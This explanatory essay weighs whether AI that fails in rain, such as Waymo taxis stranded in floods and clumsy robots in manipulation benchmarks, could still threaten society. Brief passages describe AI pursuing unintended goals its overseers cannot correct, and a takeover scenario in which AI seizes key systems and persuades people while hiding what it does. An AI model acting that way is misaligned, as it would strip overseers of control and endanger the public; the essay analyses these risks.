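# Can a computer system that cannot cope with an unexpected rainstorm still seriously threaten society?

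## The argument that a machine defeated by rain is no threat

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people use perception, judgement or reasoning. Some of it works entirely inside computers, where it plays board games, writes text and code, or sorts job applications. Some of it runs machinery, such as a driverless car or a humanoid robot. Progress has been uneven. Programs overtook the best human players of the board game Go years ago, while Waymo's driverless taxis have failed on flooded streets. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes how humanoid robots have improved vastly in a decade but are still not widely used.

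Over the same years a number of well-known people, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among them, have warned that AI could threaten humanity. A common reply is to point at the robots: if a downpour can stop the thing, it is hardly going to bring down civilisation. Written out in steps, the reply runs like this:

1. To do serious harm to society, a system has to act in the physical world.
2. To act in the physical world, a system has to adapt to surprises.
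3. This system cannot adapt even to a rainstorm.
4. So this system is no serious threat.

The argument is nearly valid. Premises 1 and 2 imply that a system must be able to adapt to surprises to cause serious harm. But premise 3 covers only one surprise, rain, so the argument needs another premise, that a system that fails in rain would also fail to cope with surprises generally. This premise is easy to leave unstated because it is roughly true of people.

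The conclusion also covers only "this system" as it stands today. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most alarmed writers on the subject, want to suspend all efforts to make machines think. As Lawfare points out, they fear hypothetical later systems that would reason and plan far better than any human, not any existing system. They could concede that today's robotaxi is harmless without changing their argument.

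### Who argues this way

The bluntest version of this argument is The Conversation's *In the event of robot apocalypse, just wait for a system crash* (2015). The essay appeared shortly after the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which the Pentagon's research agency had robots attempt ordinary tasks such as getting out of a car, climbing stairs, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall with a saw. By the essay's count, all but three teams failed to get their robot out of a stationary car, even though the car had no door. The essay advises anyone chased by a robot to go into a room and shut the door, and Scientific American's reprint, *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, puts that advice directly under the headline.

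People evolved over millions of years to walk and grasp, so walking through a doorway feels easy to them and multiplying 82 by 17 feels hard. For a computer, the multiplication is easier. The essay's joke therefore makes a good point, which is that people see a machine do something they find difficult and wrongly assume that it can do simple things too. But the essay doesn't address the opposite mistake. A machine's clumsiness with doors is poor evidence about its skill at arithmetic, or at any other task that doesn't involve physical movement.

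The best-known book-length version of the sceptical case is *Rebooting AI* (2019), by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They argued that AI's achievements up to then had come in closed systems with fixed rules, whereas the real world is open-ended. The book-summary service getAbstract paraphrases their conclusion in its review, writing that robots don't know how to turn doorknobs, let alone enslave humans. A picture on page 96 of the book shows a robot at the DARPA contest toppling backwards while trying to open a door.

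A closed door was already an unreliable defence in 2019. The Week's *Boston Dynamics' creepy robo-dogs are being taught to fight pesky humans* describes a film the robotics company had already made of a four-legged robot under orders to go through a door while a man tried to hold it off. Marcus gave a partial answer on a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*. He granted that the company's robots keep their balance when someone kicks them, but said that people had remotely controlled most of the handling of objects. Some of the book's other examples also soon became outdated. Marcus and Davis finished the text in January 2019 and repeated several of their tests that August. An Amazon image-recognition program that they had tried on details of a cluttered kitchen had improved a good deal, though it still labelled one corner of the room as confectionery.

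Marcus's own reasons for dismissing a takeover, which have little to do with doors, concern a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI with the goal of making paper clips runs out of metal and starts on the traces in human bodies. In a video talk, Marcus objects that machines are nowhere near resourceful enough to do this. He adds that a machine able to chase people down for their metal would need a lot of common sense, which ought to stop it when combined with a basic rule against harming people. He also says that machines have gone from hopeless to unbeatable at Go, a game about taking territory, without developing any desire for actual territory.

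Only the point about resourcefulness concerns ability, and it is more about inventiveness than physical ability. The point about common sense looks weak, because a swindler understands his victims well.

A system could have accurate information about what people value and act against it anyway, so it would still need a built-in rule against harm that keeps working.

Marcus's views give little support to the idea that unreliable software is safe. He worries about "lousy" AI with power over who gets a job or who goes to jail. Shortform's guide to the book summarises the danger similarly, warning that people will cede power to unreliable systems that then make idiotic mistakes. In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, the interviewer Antonia Violante asked Marcus which risk kept him up at night. He answered that people fret over unlikely scenarios such as a robot takeover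 and neglect the work of making AI trustworthy enough for driverless cars. By April 2023, in *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, he was calling for a global organisation to regulate the technology.

Other writers make the argument without the doorknob example. Mind Matters' *Sure, AI Could Run the World* (2021) starts from the brittleness of neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and treats AI world rule as a subject for Netflix films. In a version published by Neuroscience News, AI sits in a data centre, depends on people for power and hardware, and cannot act in the physical world on its own. The online essay *Memetic Judo #2* collects answers to people who do not fear an AI without a body. One of them, which the essay credits to Karl von Wendt, is that by the same reasoning a human dictator would be harmless, since he could not invade a country on his own. The comparison shows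 that harm can be done through other people, but it leaves open the harder question of whether software could get people to do it.

### What can go wrong in the rain

"It can't cope with rain" covers several failures, including failures of perception and actuation. Perception means turning sensor readings into a judgement about what is there, as when a driver looks through a wet windscreen and decides that the grey shape ahead is a parked van. Actuation means turning a decision into a physical effect through a motor, valve, brake or hand, as when the driver presses the pedal and the car slows. Either can fail while the other works. The driver may see the van in time but skid into it, or may hit it despite excellent brakes because he never saw it.

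Physical competence is the ability to perceive and act reliably in the material world, including recovering from mistakes. A toddler stacking a block shows some of it when she puts her fingers on the flat sides because a corner might slip. *Easy for you, tough for a robot*, in Science News Explores, explains that this grip holds even when perception or control is slightly off. On The Jim Rutt Show, Marcus described a harder case, putting away a fan on a long stalk for the winter. When someone lifts the fan, its base, which is only a loose holder, unexpectedly drops, and they have to compensate on the spot. His housekeeper could do that, but no robot of 2019 could. Spectacular stunts are a bad guide to this sort of skill, since humanoid robots can do backflips easily but struggle with stairs, according to Fortune (2025).

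Surprises matter most in an open environment, where nobody can list every possible event in advance. Chess is a closed environment because its rules fix every legal move, but in a family kitchen there may be a cat on the worktop or milk on the floor. Scientific American noted in an article on humanoids that homes, outdoor spaces and construction sites vary far more than highways. Because of this variation, engineers build many robots for warehouses or factories and give each one a single job.

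A brittle system works well under familiar conditions but fails sharply when they change slightly. A supermarket self-checkout is brittle if it runs smoothly until a shopper puts a bag in the wrong place. Brittleness differs from weakness because a weak system does badly everywhere, so users can expect it to fail. Marcus's example on the podcast was a program that had apparently mastered an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program made many mistakes.

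Finally, reasoning ability is the ability to solve problems posed in text, code, images or symbols, such as filling in a tax return or finding the fault in a spreadsheet. None of the four premises covers it. Anyone who makes the argument must hold either that reasoning ability does no serious harm without physical competence, or that a system with poor physical competence will also reason poorly.

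### How much harm counts as serious

A serious threat means a real chance of harm at one of four levels. The lowest is wide disruption, in which large numbers of people lose electricity, payments or transport for days. The second is mass casualties. The third is lasting loss of human control, in which people can no longer stop or correct the systems that run important parts of their society, and cannot regain that power. This can begin without any deaths. The fourth is extinction.

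Different levels of threat require very different capabilities. Researchers who studied how AI might wipe out humankind concluded in Scientific American that it would have to acquire extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as nuclear launch or chemical manufacturing, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating once no humans were left to support it. They thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Causing a three-day blackout requires much less, and the system would not need to survive without human maintenance. A failure in the rain could therefore be good evidence against a risk of extinction but poor evidence against a risk of disruption, and a single yes or no on whether the system is a threat would hide that difference.

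### Accident, misuse and aims of its own

A system can be dangerous because it does the wrong thing by accident. Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, thinks this is the danger to worry about. In the 1980s, he was one of the British computer scientists who argued against the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. Earlier warning systems were dangerous because they were bad at perceiving the open sky. According to Motherboard, they had mistaken flocks of birds and the rising moon for an attack, and a human in the loop prevented retaliation.

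Misuse is different, because a person supplies the purpose and can often make up for what the system lacks, by choosing a task that suits it or stepping in when it gets stuck. For example, a fraudster who uses a program to write convincing letters can post them without its help.

A system can also be dangerous because it pursues goals that the people in charge of it did not intend and cannot easily correct. This requires no malice, as Bostrom's example of the paper-clip maker shows. Brookings quotes a line that separates this danger from misuse: the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. Accidents do not fit well into either category, since a system can mistake the moon for a missile even when the right people have full control of it.

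The argument from rain assumes that the threat is a robot with aims of its own. Its premises are plausible when such a robot is chasing someone through a building. "Shut the door" is good advice if the robot has no accomplice to open it, and the attack ends if the robot slips on a wet floor. The premises fit misuse less well, because the person misusing the system can deal with obstacles that the system can't. For accidents, the argument may even support the opposite conclusion, since a system's failure to cope with the weather can itself cause the harm.

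Two of the argument's claims therefore need testing. The first is that a system has to act with its own body, though it might act through computer networks, people or machinery it already controls. The second, which is unstated, is that failure in the rain reveals a wider inability that would equally affect the system in a computer network or a conversation.

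## How rain defeats a self-driving car, and what harm follows

A driverless car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors take readings of the street, and perception software uses them to identify and locate objects such as kerbs, vans and cyclists. Prediction software estimates where moving objects will be a few seconds later. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and actuation carries out that choice. If the software can't find a plan that it rates as safe, the car can't continue the trip and resorts to its fallback, which might be to pull over, stop where it is, or ask the company's remote staff for help.

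A storm can disrupt every stage of self-driving. Raindrops weaken the sensors' signals, and the perception software may then miss a pedestrian or mistake spray for a solid object. Other drivers become harder to predict because they swerve around puddles. The planner may choose a speed that suits a dry road, but the car takes longer to stop on a wet one. If the car stops as a precaution, it may stop in floodwater.

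### Rain in the air

Driverless cars usually carry cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their echoes to measure distance, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Rain weakens both signals on the way out and back. It also leaves drops on the sensors, produces its own echoes and changes how strongly objects reflect the signals.

Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, measured these effects in an indoor test hall. They placed an adult pedestrian dummy at eight distances between 3 and 44 metres from a lidar and a radar, and tested artificial rain at 16 millimetres an hour, which already counts as heavy, and at 98, the most their equipment could produce. In the formula they started from, the loss of signal (in decibels) is proportional to *r*^α, where *r* is the rainfall rate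 and α is 0.67 for lidar and about 0.72 for radar. By that formula, the sixfold increase in rain from 16 to 98 millimetres an hour makes the loss between three and four times as large. Rain affected the radar slightly more than the lidar, while fog was far worse for the lidar. In the heaviest rain, the radar also registered more points than expected out to 15 metres, probably because the rain added echoes that the radar's filter didn't remove.

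The rainfall figures in such tests may be higher than the amount of rain that actually fell. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites measurements at an outdoor rain simulator where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. A sensor that passed a test at the highest setting would have faced less than two-thirds of the stated rainfall.

Still, laboratory rain is much heavier than the rain in an ordinary storm. On 18 November 2026, when several Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco, the city centre received 58.7 millimetres over the whole day, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The test hall's strongest setting would have produced that much in 36 minutes. Waymo's cars can drive in heavy rain, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6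 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), but standing water has repeatedly stopped them.

### Water on the road

Lidar can measure a dry road because rough asphalt scatters light in all directions, including back towards the sensor. Standing water acts more like a mirror and reflects most of the light away from the car. In the data used in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), wet roads are the main cause of missing lidar points on road surfaces, and the amount of light that returns to the sensor depends on the water's depth.

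Sometimes the deflected pulse hits a wall or another car and comes back by the same route. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) describes how the lidar may then calculate the position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, which places a point behind the reflective surface. If that surface is a puddle, the point is underground. In the road tests of *All Weather Perception* (2016), scattering off a wet road made the lidar place the ground below its true level. Puddles can also mislead cameras, because they can look like the sky or the headlights reflected in them.

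A self-driving car has to detect water on the road and also judge how deep it is. A flooded underpass and a wet car park can have the same flat, shiny surface, and muddy water hides the bottom. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (2017) presents a detector that used polarising filters to pick out light reflected from water. It worked at a wide range of distances, but it also flagged amounts of water too small to matter. The researchers suggested that a later version might calculate depth from how the water's colour changes with the viewing angle.

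People judge depth by other clues, such as how far the water reaches up the wheels of the car ahead, or their memory that the road dips under the bridge. Software could do something similar with a map of the dry road, by subtracting the height of the road from the height of the water's surface. But data for developing such methods are scarce. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026), in *FRED*, released what they believe is the first collection of driving data on flooded roads to combine cameras, lidar and precise position. They drove as close to the water as was safe at five places, mostly after a major flood around Brisbane in early 2025, and returned months later to record the same roads dry. One of the main earlier collections held 985 images of puddles, and it went offline when the service that stored it shut down.

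Without a reliable estimate of water depth, a planner that treats all water as dangerous will stop the car for puddles, and one that treats most water as passable will eventually drive it into a flood. Waymo's cars have made both mistakes. SFist (2026) reports that earlier ones halted in the middle of traffic over small puddles, and speculates that the cars later drove into floods because of an overcorrection.

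### The car in the creek

On 20 April 2026, when San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 millimetres) of rain, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the federal regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood washed it into Salado Creek. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had got stuck in floodwater in the same city about two weeks earlier. The company had opened there only in February.

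The car's sensors and perception software had therefore detected the water as at least a possible danger, and the planner responded by slowing down and driving in. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the depth or estimated it well enough and gave it too little weight.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. It covered 3,791 driving systems, which were all those on cars capable of driverless operation at the time. Waymo owns the entire fleet, so no customers had to bring cars in for repair, and it had applied its interim remedy to every car on the day of the accident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA described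 the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report once it had one.

### Forecasts in place of judgement

The interim remedy changed where and when the car was allowed to drive, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep it off fast roads that were likely to flood. It did not make the car any better at dealing with a flood.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work, which can include particular roads, speeds, times of day and kinds of weather. The domain has legal force in California. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* refers to an expanded domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. This arrangement is sensible because developers only have to prove that a car can cope with the conditions in its domain. But someone has to notice when conditions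 no longer fall within the domain, and that can happen within minutes on a street where a car is already driving.

For flooding, Waymo relies heavily on forecasts and official alerts. On Christmas Day 2025 it paused its San Francisco service in response to a flash flood warning, KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. This method failed in Atlanta on 20 May 2026, a month after the new restrictions came in. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, and storm drains clogged with debris. An empty Waymo got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

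Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for a local newspaper, was a passenger in another Waymo during the same storm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours:

- The car first tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
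- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt and stayed there for five to ten minutes before getting itself out.
- Under a bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through easily. The Waymo took the right lane, where there was more water, and got stuck again.

At the first stop, the fallback manoeuvre meant to make the car safe put it in the water. At the third, Knudsen could see from the back seat that other cars were getting through on the left, but the car missed this clue. An Uber with a human driver eventually picked her up.

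Human drivers also had trouble that afternoon. FOX 5 Atlanta reported several ordinary vehicles completely submerged and a motorway closed in one direction. The strandings alone therefore don't prove that Waymo's cars handle floods worse than the average driver does. The lane under the bridge is better evidence that they do.

Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. The Atlanta pause lasted a week. A pause of this kind covers every car in a city because the cars share their software, so if one can't judge the depth of water, the others can't either. A taxi firm with human drivers could keep running with only the drivers who know which underpasses flood.

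Waymo had hours of notice before a storm hit San Francisco on 18 November. It tracked the storm, reduced the number of cars on the road and kept in touch with the city's emergency managers. At least five of its cars still got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor, and the company halted its Bay Area service from shortly after 11 a.m. until the next day. One passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, sat in a flooded junction while other drivers honked. Infobae reports that staff took half an hour to move the car remotely into the right-hand lane.

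The following week Waymo stopped its Bay Area taxis at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, and gave no date for their return. By then the forecast was milder than the mayor's first warnings, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, but the pause went ahead. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. Forecasters, company staff and the mayor's office had provided that knowledge over several days of discussion.

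Waymo as an organisation can therefore cope with rain by suspending its taxi service when a storm is forecast. But it loses a good deal of service on days when the cars would have been fine, and this approach works only for floods that someone predicts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather service forecasts, and got no answer.

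Waymo used the same method in its next recall, over cars that drove at speed into closed motorway construction zones. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted where the cars could drive as an interim remedy and planned to improve their detection later.

### A fleet that stops together

The largest of these stoppages followed a power cut rather than rain. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped short of the dead lights with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of junctions. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

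Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would occasionally send staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and that cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

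The fallback was limited by the number of people available to answer. A single car can get help in seconds, but if hundreds need help with the same problem at once, each must also wait while staff deal with the others. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once from the same cause. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. He also raised the worse possibility that a power cut might take down the mobile networks and leave the cars with no remote help.

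The standard that grades driving automation expects a highly automated car to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith also wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that condition. A car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower grade. Stopping there leaves the passenger fairly safe but moves some of the risk to people outside the car, for example by forcing an ambulance behind it to find another way round.

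In December, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had been told that Waymos were blocking some emergency vehicles. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could endanger lives by delaying rescuers. Taxis run by another company, the Chinese firm Baidu, have also frozen in traffic. At least a hundred stopped abruptly in one city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

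### How much harm, and what kept it small

The floods did modest damage. One car ended up in a creek, others blocked junctions or needed rescuing, passengers lost time, and whole cities lost a taxi service for a day to a week or more. News reports of the floods in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco describe no injuries to anyone in or around a Waymo. In earlier Phoenix floods, cars got stuck with passengers on board, and Government Technology reported no injuries then either. This harm falls far short of wide disruption, the lowest level of serious threat.

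Some of that was luck. The car that went into Salado Creek could have had passengers, and Knudsen's car drove onto a flooded road at normal speed with her in it. But there were three other reasons that were more dependable than luck.

A car can usually stop, which removes most of the danger. A stationary taxi in shallow water is a nuisance. But stopping is not enough in a rising flood, and a car can't wait indefinitely elsewhere either. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos sat in San Francisco's post-fireworks gridlock for so long that some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

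The fleet was also small, with fewer than 4,000 driverless systems in about a dozen American cities, where most people travelled by other means. When Waymo withdrew its cars, its customers could get rides from other services.

Finally, the cars had an operator that could withdraw them. Waymo owns every car, can change the rules for all of them within a day, and was willing to do so. During the power cut, Lurie called its chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and the company complied.

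A system that must keep running would lack the first of these protections and probably the last. Software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid can't pull over when it meets something unfamiliar, because stopping would itself cause the harm. Its operator may have the authority to switch it off, but can do so safely only if people or older equipment are ready to take over at once. Even for taxis, the small fleet is only a temporary protection. If Waymo succeeds, a city may come to depend on its cars for getting to work or leaving ahead of a flood, and a pause at 4 a.m. would then leave people without the transport they needed to escape the storm.

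## How far robots' physical skill lags behind AI reasoning

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, yet nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained the difference by evolution, as does The Conversation's essay on doorways and multiplication. He estimated that the brain's machinery for seeing and moving is about a billion years old, while abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old.

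Moravec's paradox doesn't imply that the gap is any particular size, or that it will last. AI reasoning has advanced beyond draughts. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. Three months later, another version of Gemini scored highest among the AI models in a test of delivering butter with a small robot. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while people managed 95%.

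### A planner and a controller

Many current robots use two neural networks to carry out a request such as clearing the table. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses the steps and their order, perhaps starting with putting the blue mug in the sink. A vision-language-action model then moves the arm. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, such as joint angles and gripper positions, which simpler software converts into motor commands. The model repeats this with new images many times during a single grasp, in case the mug has slipped.

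The second network is usually trained first on text and images. A person then steers the robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and the network learns to imitate the recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, roboticist Benjie Holson explained that this order helps because the network already has some information about what a teapot is and why people put water in it before anyone demonstrates how to make tea.

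Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) noted in *Butter-Bench* that Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, used a fairly small language model as its planner. They took this as a sign that more reasoning would not yet help with jobs such as unloading a dishwasher, because the network that moves the arm was the weaker part. To also measure how good the best planners were, they needed a robot whose movements were too simple to go wrong.

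### Delivering butter without arms

The test used a wheeled robot with cameras and lidar but no arms. A language model controlled it with commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" and "go to this point on the map", and could send messages to people in the building. The six tasks included finding the parcels by the door, working out which bag probably held the butter, and making the whole delivery. Each model tried each task five times. Three people then did the same tasks by controlling the robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

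Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 37% and GPT-5 30%. A version of Gemini with extra training for robotics scored 27%, lower than the ordinary version. In one task, the robot was sent to a user who had moved away from the spot marked on the map, and it had to ask where they were. Every model failed this task every time, while all three people got it right. Another task required the robot to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 sent it back to its charging dock six seconds after announcing its arrival.

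The models were also bad with maps. When the researchers limited each movement to four metres, the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, even when walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of a paper bag, became disoriented and gave up. In early trials, a model identified a staircase as a hazard, moved the robot closer to photograph it as a warning, and drove it off the edge.

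The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the human score rests on only three people and newer models may well do better than those of 2025. The models' errors are more informative. The robot had no hands, so clumsy handling can't explain why the models planning its actions misread maps and pictures and failed to register that someone had left. Some of the weakness is therefore in the same models that do well on written problems, not only in the robot's body.

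### Arms, clutter and unfamiliar tables

In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well robot control programs cope with distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. They used a real robot arm that costs about $200 and kept the lighting constant by putting it in a photographer's light box. They trained seven programs on 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks.

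The best program, a vision-language-action model called π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 54% of its attempts at the familiar tasks. The researchers then altered eight of the tasks, and its success rate on those fell from 55% to 35%. It handled new colours well, putting bread on a yellow plate every time although its training examples had contained only red and blue plates. But it never lifted a bowl or pressed a button the right number of times when that number was missing from the demonstrations. Some of the programs just kept shaking the pepper. With five attempts per task the individual figures are rough, but changing the count clearly reduced success more than changing the plate did.

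Simulations allow far more attempts than tests on physical robots. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated test with 44 tasks. The company trained four models on the same demonstrations, then varied conditions such as the lighting, objects, instructions and table height. The strongest model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. That model was X Square Robot's own, which is a reason to be wary of the ranking, but the other three also got worse. The success rate of one of them, π0.5, fell from 26.1% to 16.1%.

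Some skills declined far more than the average. The company's model opened a door in 90% of attempts under familiar conditions but only 2.5% under changed ones. Its success rate at putting a cup on a plate fell from 90% to zero. Sweeping up rubbish held up much better, falling from 92.5% to 67.5%. A buyer who had watched only the familiar versions could not have told which of these skills would still work in another room.

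*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on eight tasks in simulated rooms filled with clutter and hidden objects. The highest score on any task was 26.6%, for picking up an object by the appropriate part, such as a hot pan by its handle. Success roughly doubled when the researchers stopped checking which part the gripper held, so the models could often grasp the pan but didn't reliably choose the handle. No model ever got an object out of a closed drawer or similar container. In a task with ordinary clutter, having five or more objects close to the target cut success by over half, mostly because the arm reached for the wrong object.

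The simulated arm was capable of all this, since the researchers had kept only scenes that a conventional planning program could solve when given the exact position of every object. That program therefore scored 100%. The learned models had to get the same information from camera images, which accounted for much of the difference. The team also had four image-reading models classify videos of the attempts as successes or as one of four types of failure. The best model averaged 52%. Gemini 3.1 often reported that the gripper had touched an object when it had touched nothing.

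The simulations are reasonable guides to which models and tasks do better, but they are less reliable for any single percentage. Guru and colleagues compared theirs with 295 attempts by real robots to pick objects out of clutter. The five models ranked in the same order in both, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.79. X Square Robot found a correlation of 0.74 across eight tasks with one model, but on delicate tasks the model's success rates were much lower in simulation than in reality.

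### Why hands are hard to teach

Language models learned from the huge amount of text people had already written, but nobody had been recording the forces and joint angles involved in washing dishes. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence recorded 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI (2026). Holson warned in Scientific American that the robot might still fail with a different sock, table or lamp, and that each step towards making it work in more situations seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, a skill that took eight hours of data to teach on one table would need 80 hours to extend once and 800 to extend again.

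The shortage of training data is worst for awkward situations. All five models that Guru and colleagues tested had learned from the same collection of robot recordings. Only about one in six of the recordings the researchers sampled had four or more objects near the target. The models tended to succeed in the same scenes despite their different designs. The researchers suspect that the shared training data is the cause, although scenes that are easier for any robot would produce some of the same pattern.

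Companies are making considerable efforts to collect more data for training robots. The Hindustan Times describes Asimov, a San Francisco start-up that pays people to wear sensors at work and offers free three-hour house cleans by cleaners who wear them. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks, including some in a mock convenience store.

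Simulated practice is cheaper than physical practice, and it explains why robots are so good at acrobatics. A robot can rehearse a backflip thousands of times in software, and a real floor behaves much like a simulated one. A bag of crisps is harder to simulate because it changes shape when someone picks it up. Jim Fan, the director of robotics at the chip company Nvidia, calls the result the "blind gymnast" problem: a robot can perform an impressive routine but struggles when an unexpected obstacle, such as a kerb or a small child, gets in the way.

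A second explanation is that robots have a poor sense of touch. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were hoping to teach robots with videos of people at work, which leave out everything the hands feel. By his figure, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Robotics has nothing comparable, nor any established way to collect such data. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, notes in the Hindustan Times that people can find a single grain of sand by touch and that no robot hand is that sensitive.

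Holson accepts that touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far behind cameras. He had expected spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robot did both with cameras alone. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the network can infer the force from that.

This is good evidence that such tasks are possible without touch, but it doesn't show that cameras are enough for reliable work. In X Square Robot's simulation, all four trained models scored zero at plugging in a charger and at driving a screw, tasks where the last few millimetres matter and the gripper may block the view. The lack of touch may not fully explain these failures, since OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra got much further with the charger using camera images and joint readings.

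Long tasks add another difficulty because errors build up. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step ones. To complete 95% of hundred-step tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

The formula assumes that the robot can't recover from a mistake, but its success rate depends heavily on whether it can. In the *X2Real Technical Report*, a model trained on real robots tried to put a spoon in a bowl in simulation, and typically missed many times before picking the spoon up. It still succeeded in 80% of attempts, because a miss left the spoon roughly as it was. The same model put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of attempts with a real robot but never in simulation, where a failed placement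 could fold the legs of the glasses. The model had not learned what to do with folded glasses.

A robot also needs to keep track of what it has already done. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's latest model can store up to 15 minutes of its own activity by compressing it into text. That is much less than the hours it takes to assemble kitchen cabinets.

Finally, robots wear out. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually break, and Reflex, a robot company in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend every two seconds, that is about 15 months of continuous work. Even with better software, someone would still have to replace the wires.

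### What robots have managed all the same

In September 2025, Holson published a list of 15 household challenges for robots, called the Humanoid Olympics. They included opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed most of the 15 in about three and a half months (11 by Scientific American's count, 10 by Understanding AI's).

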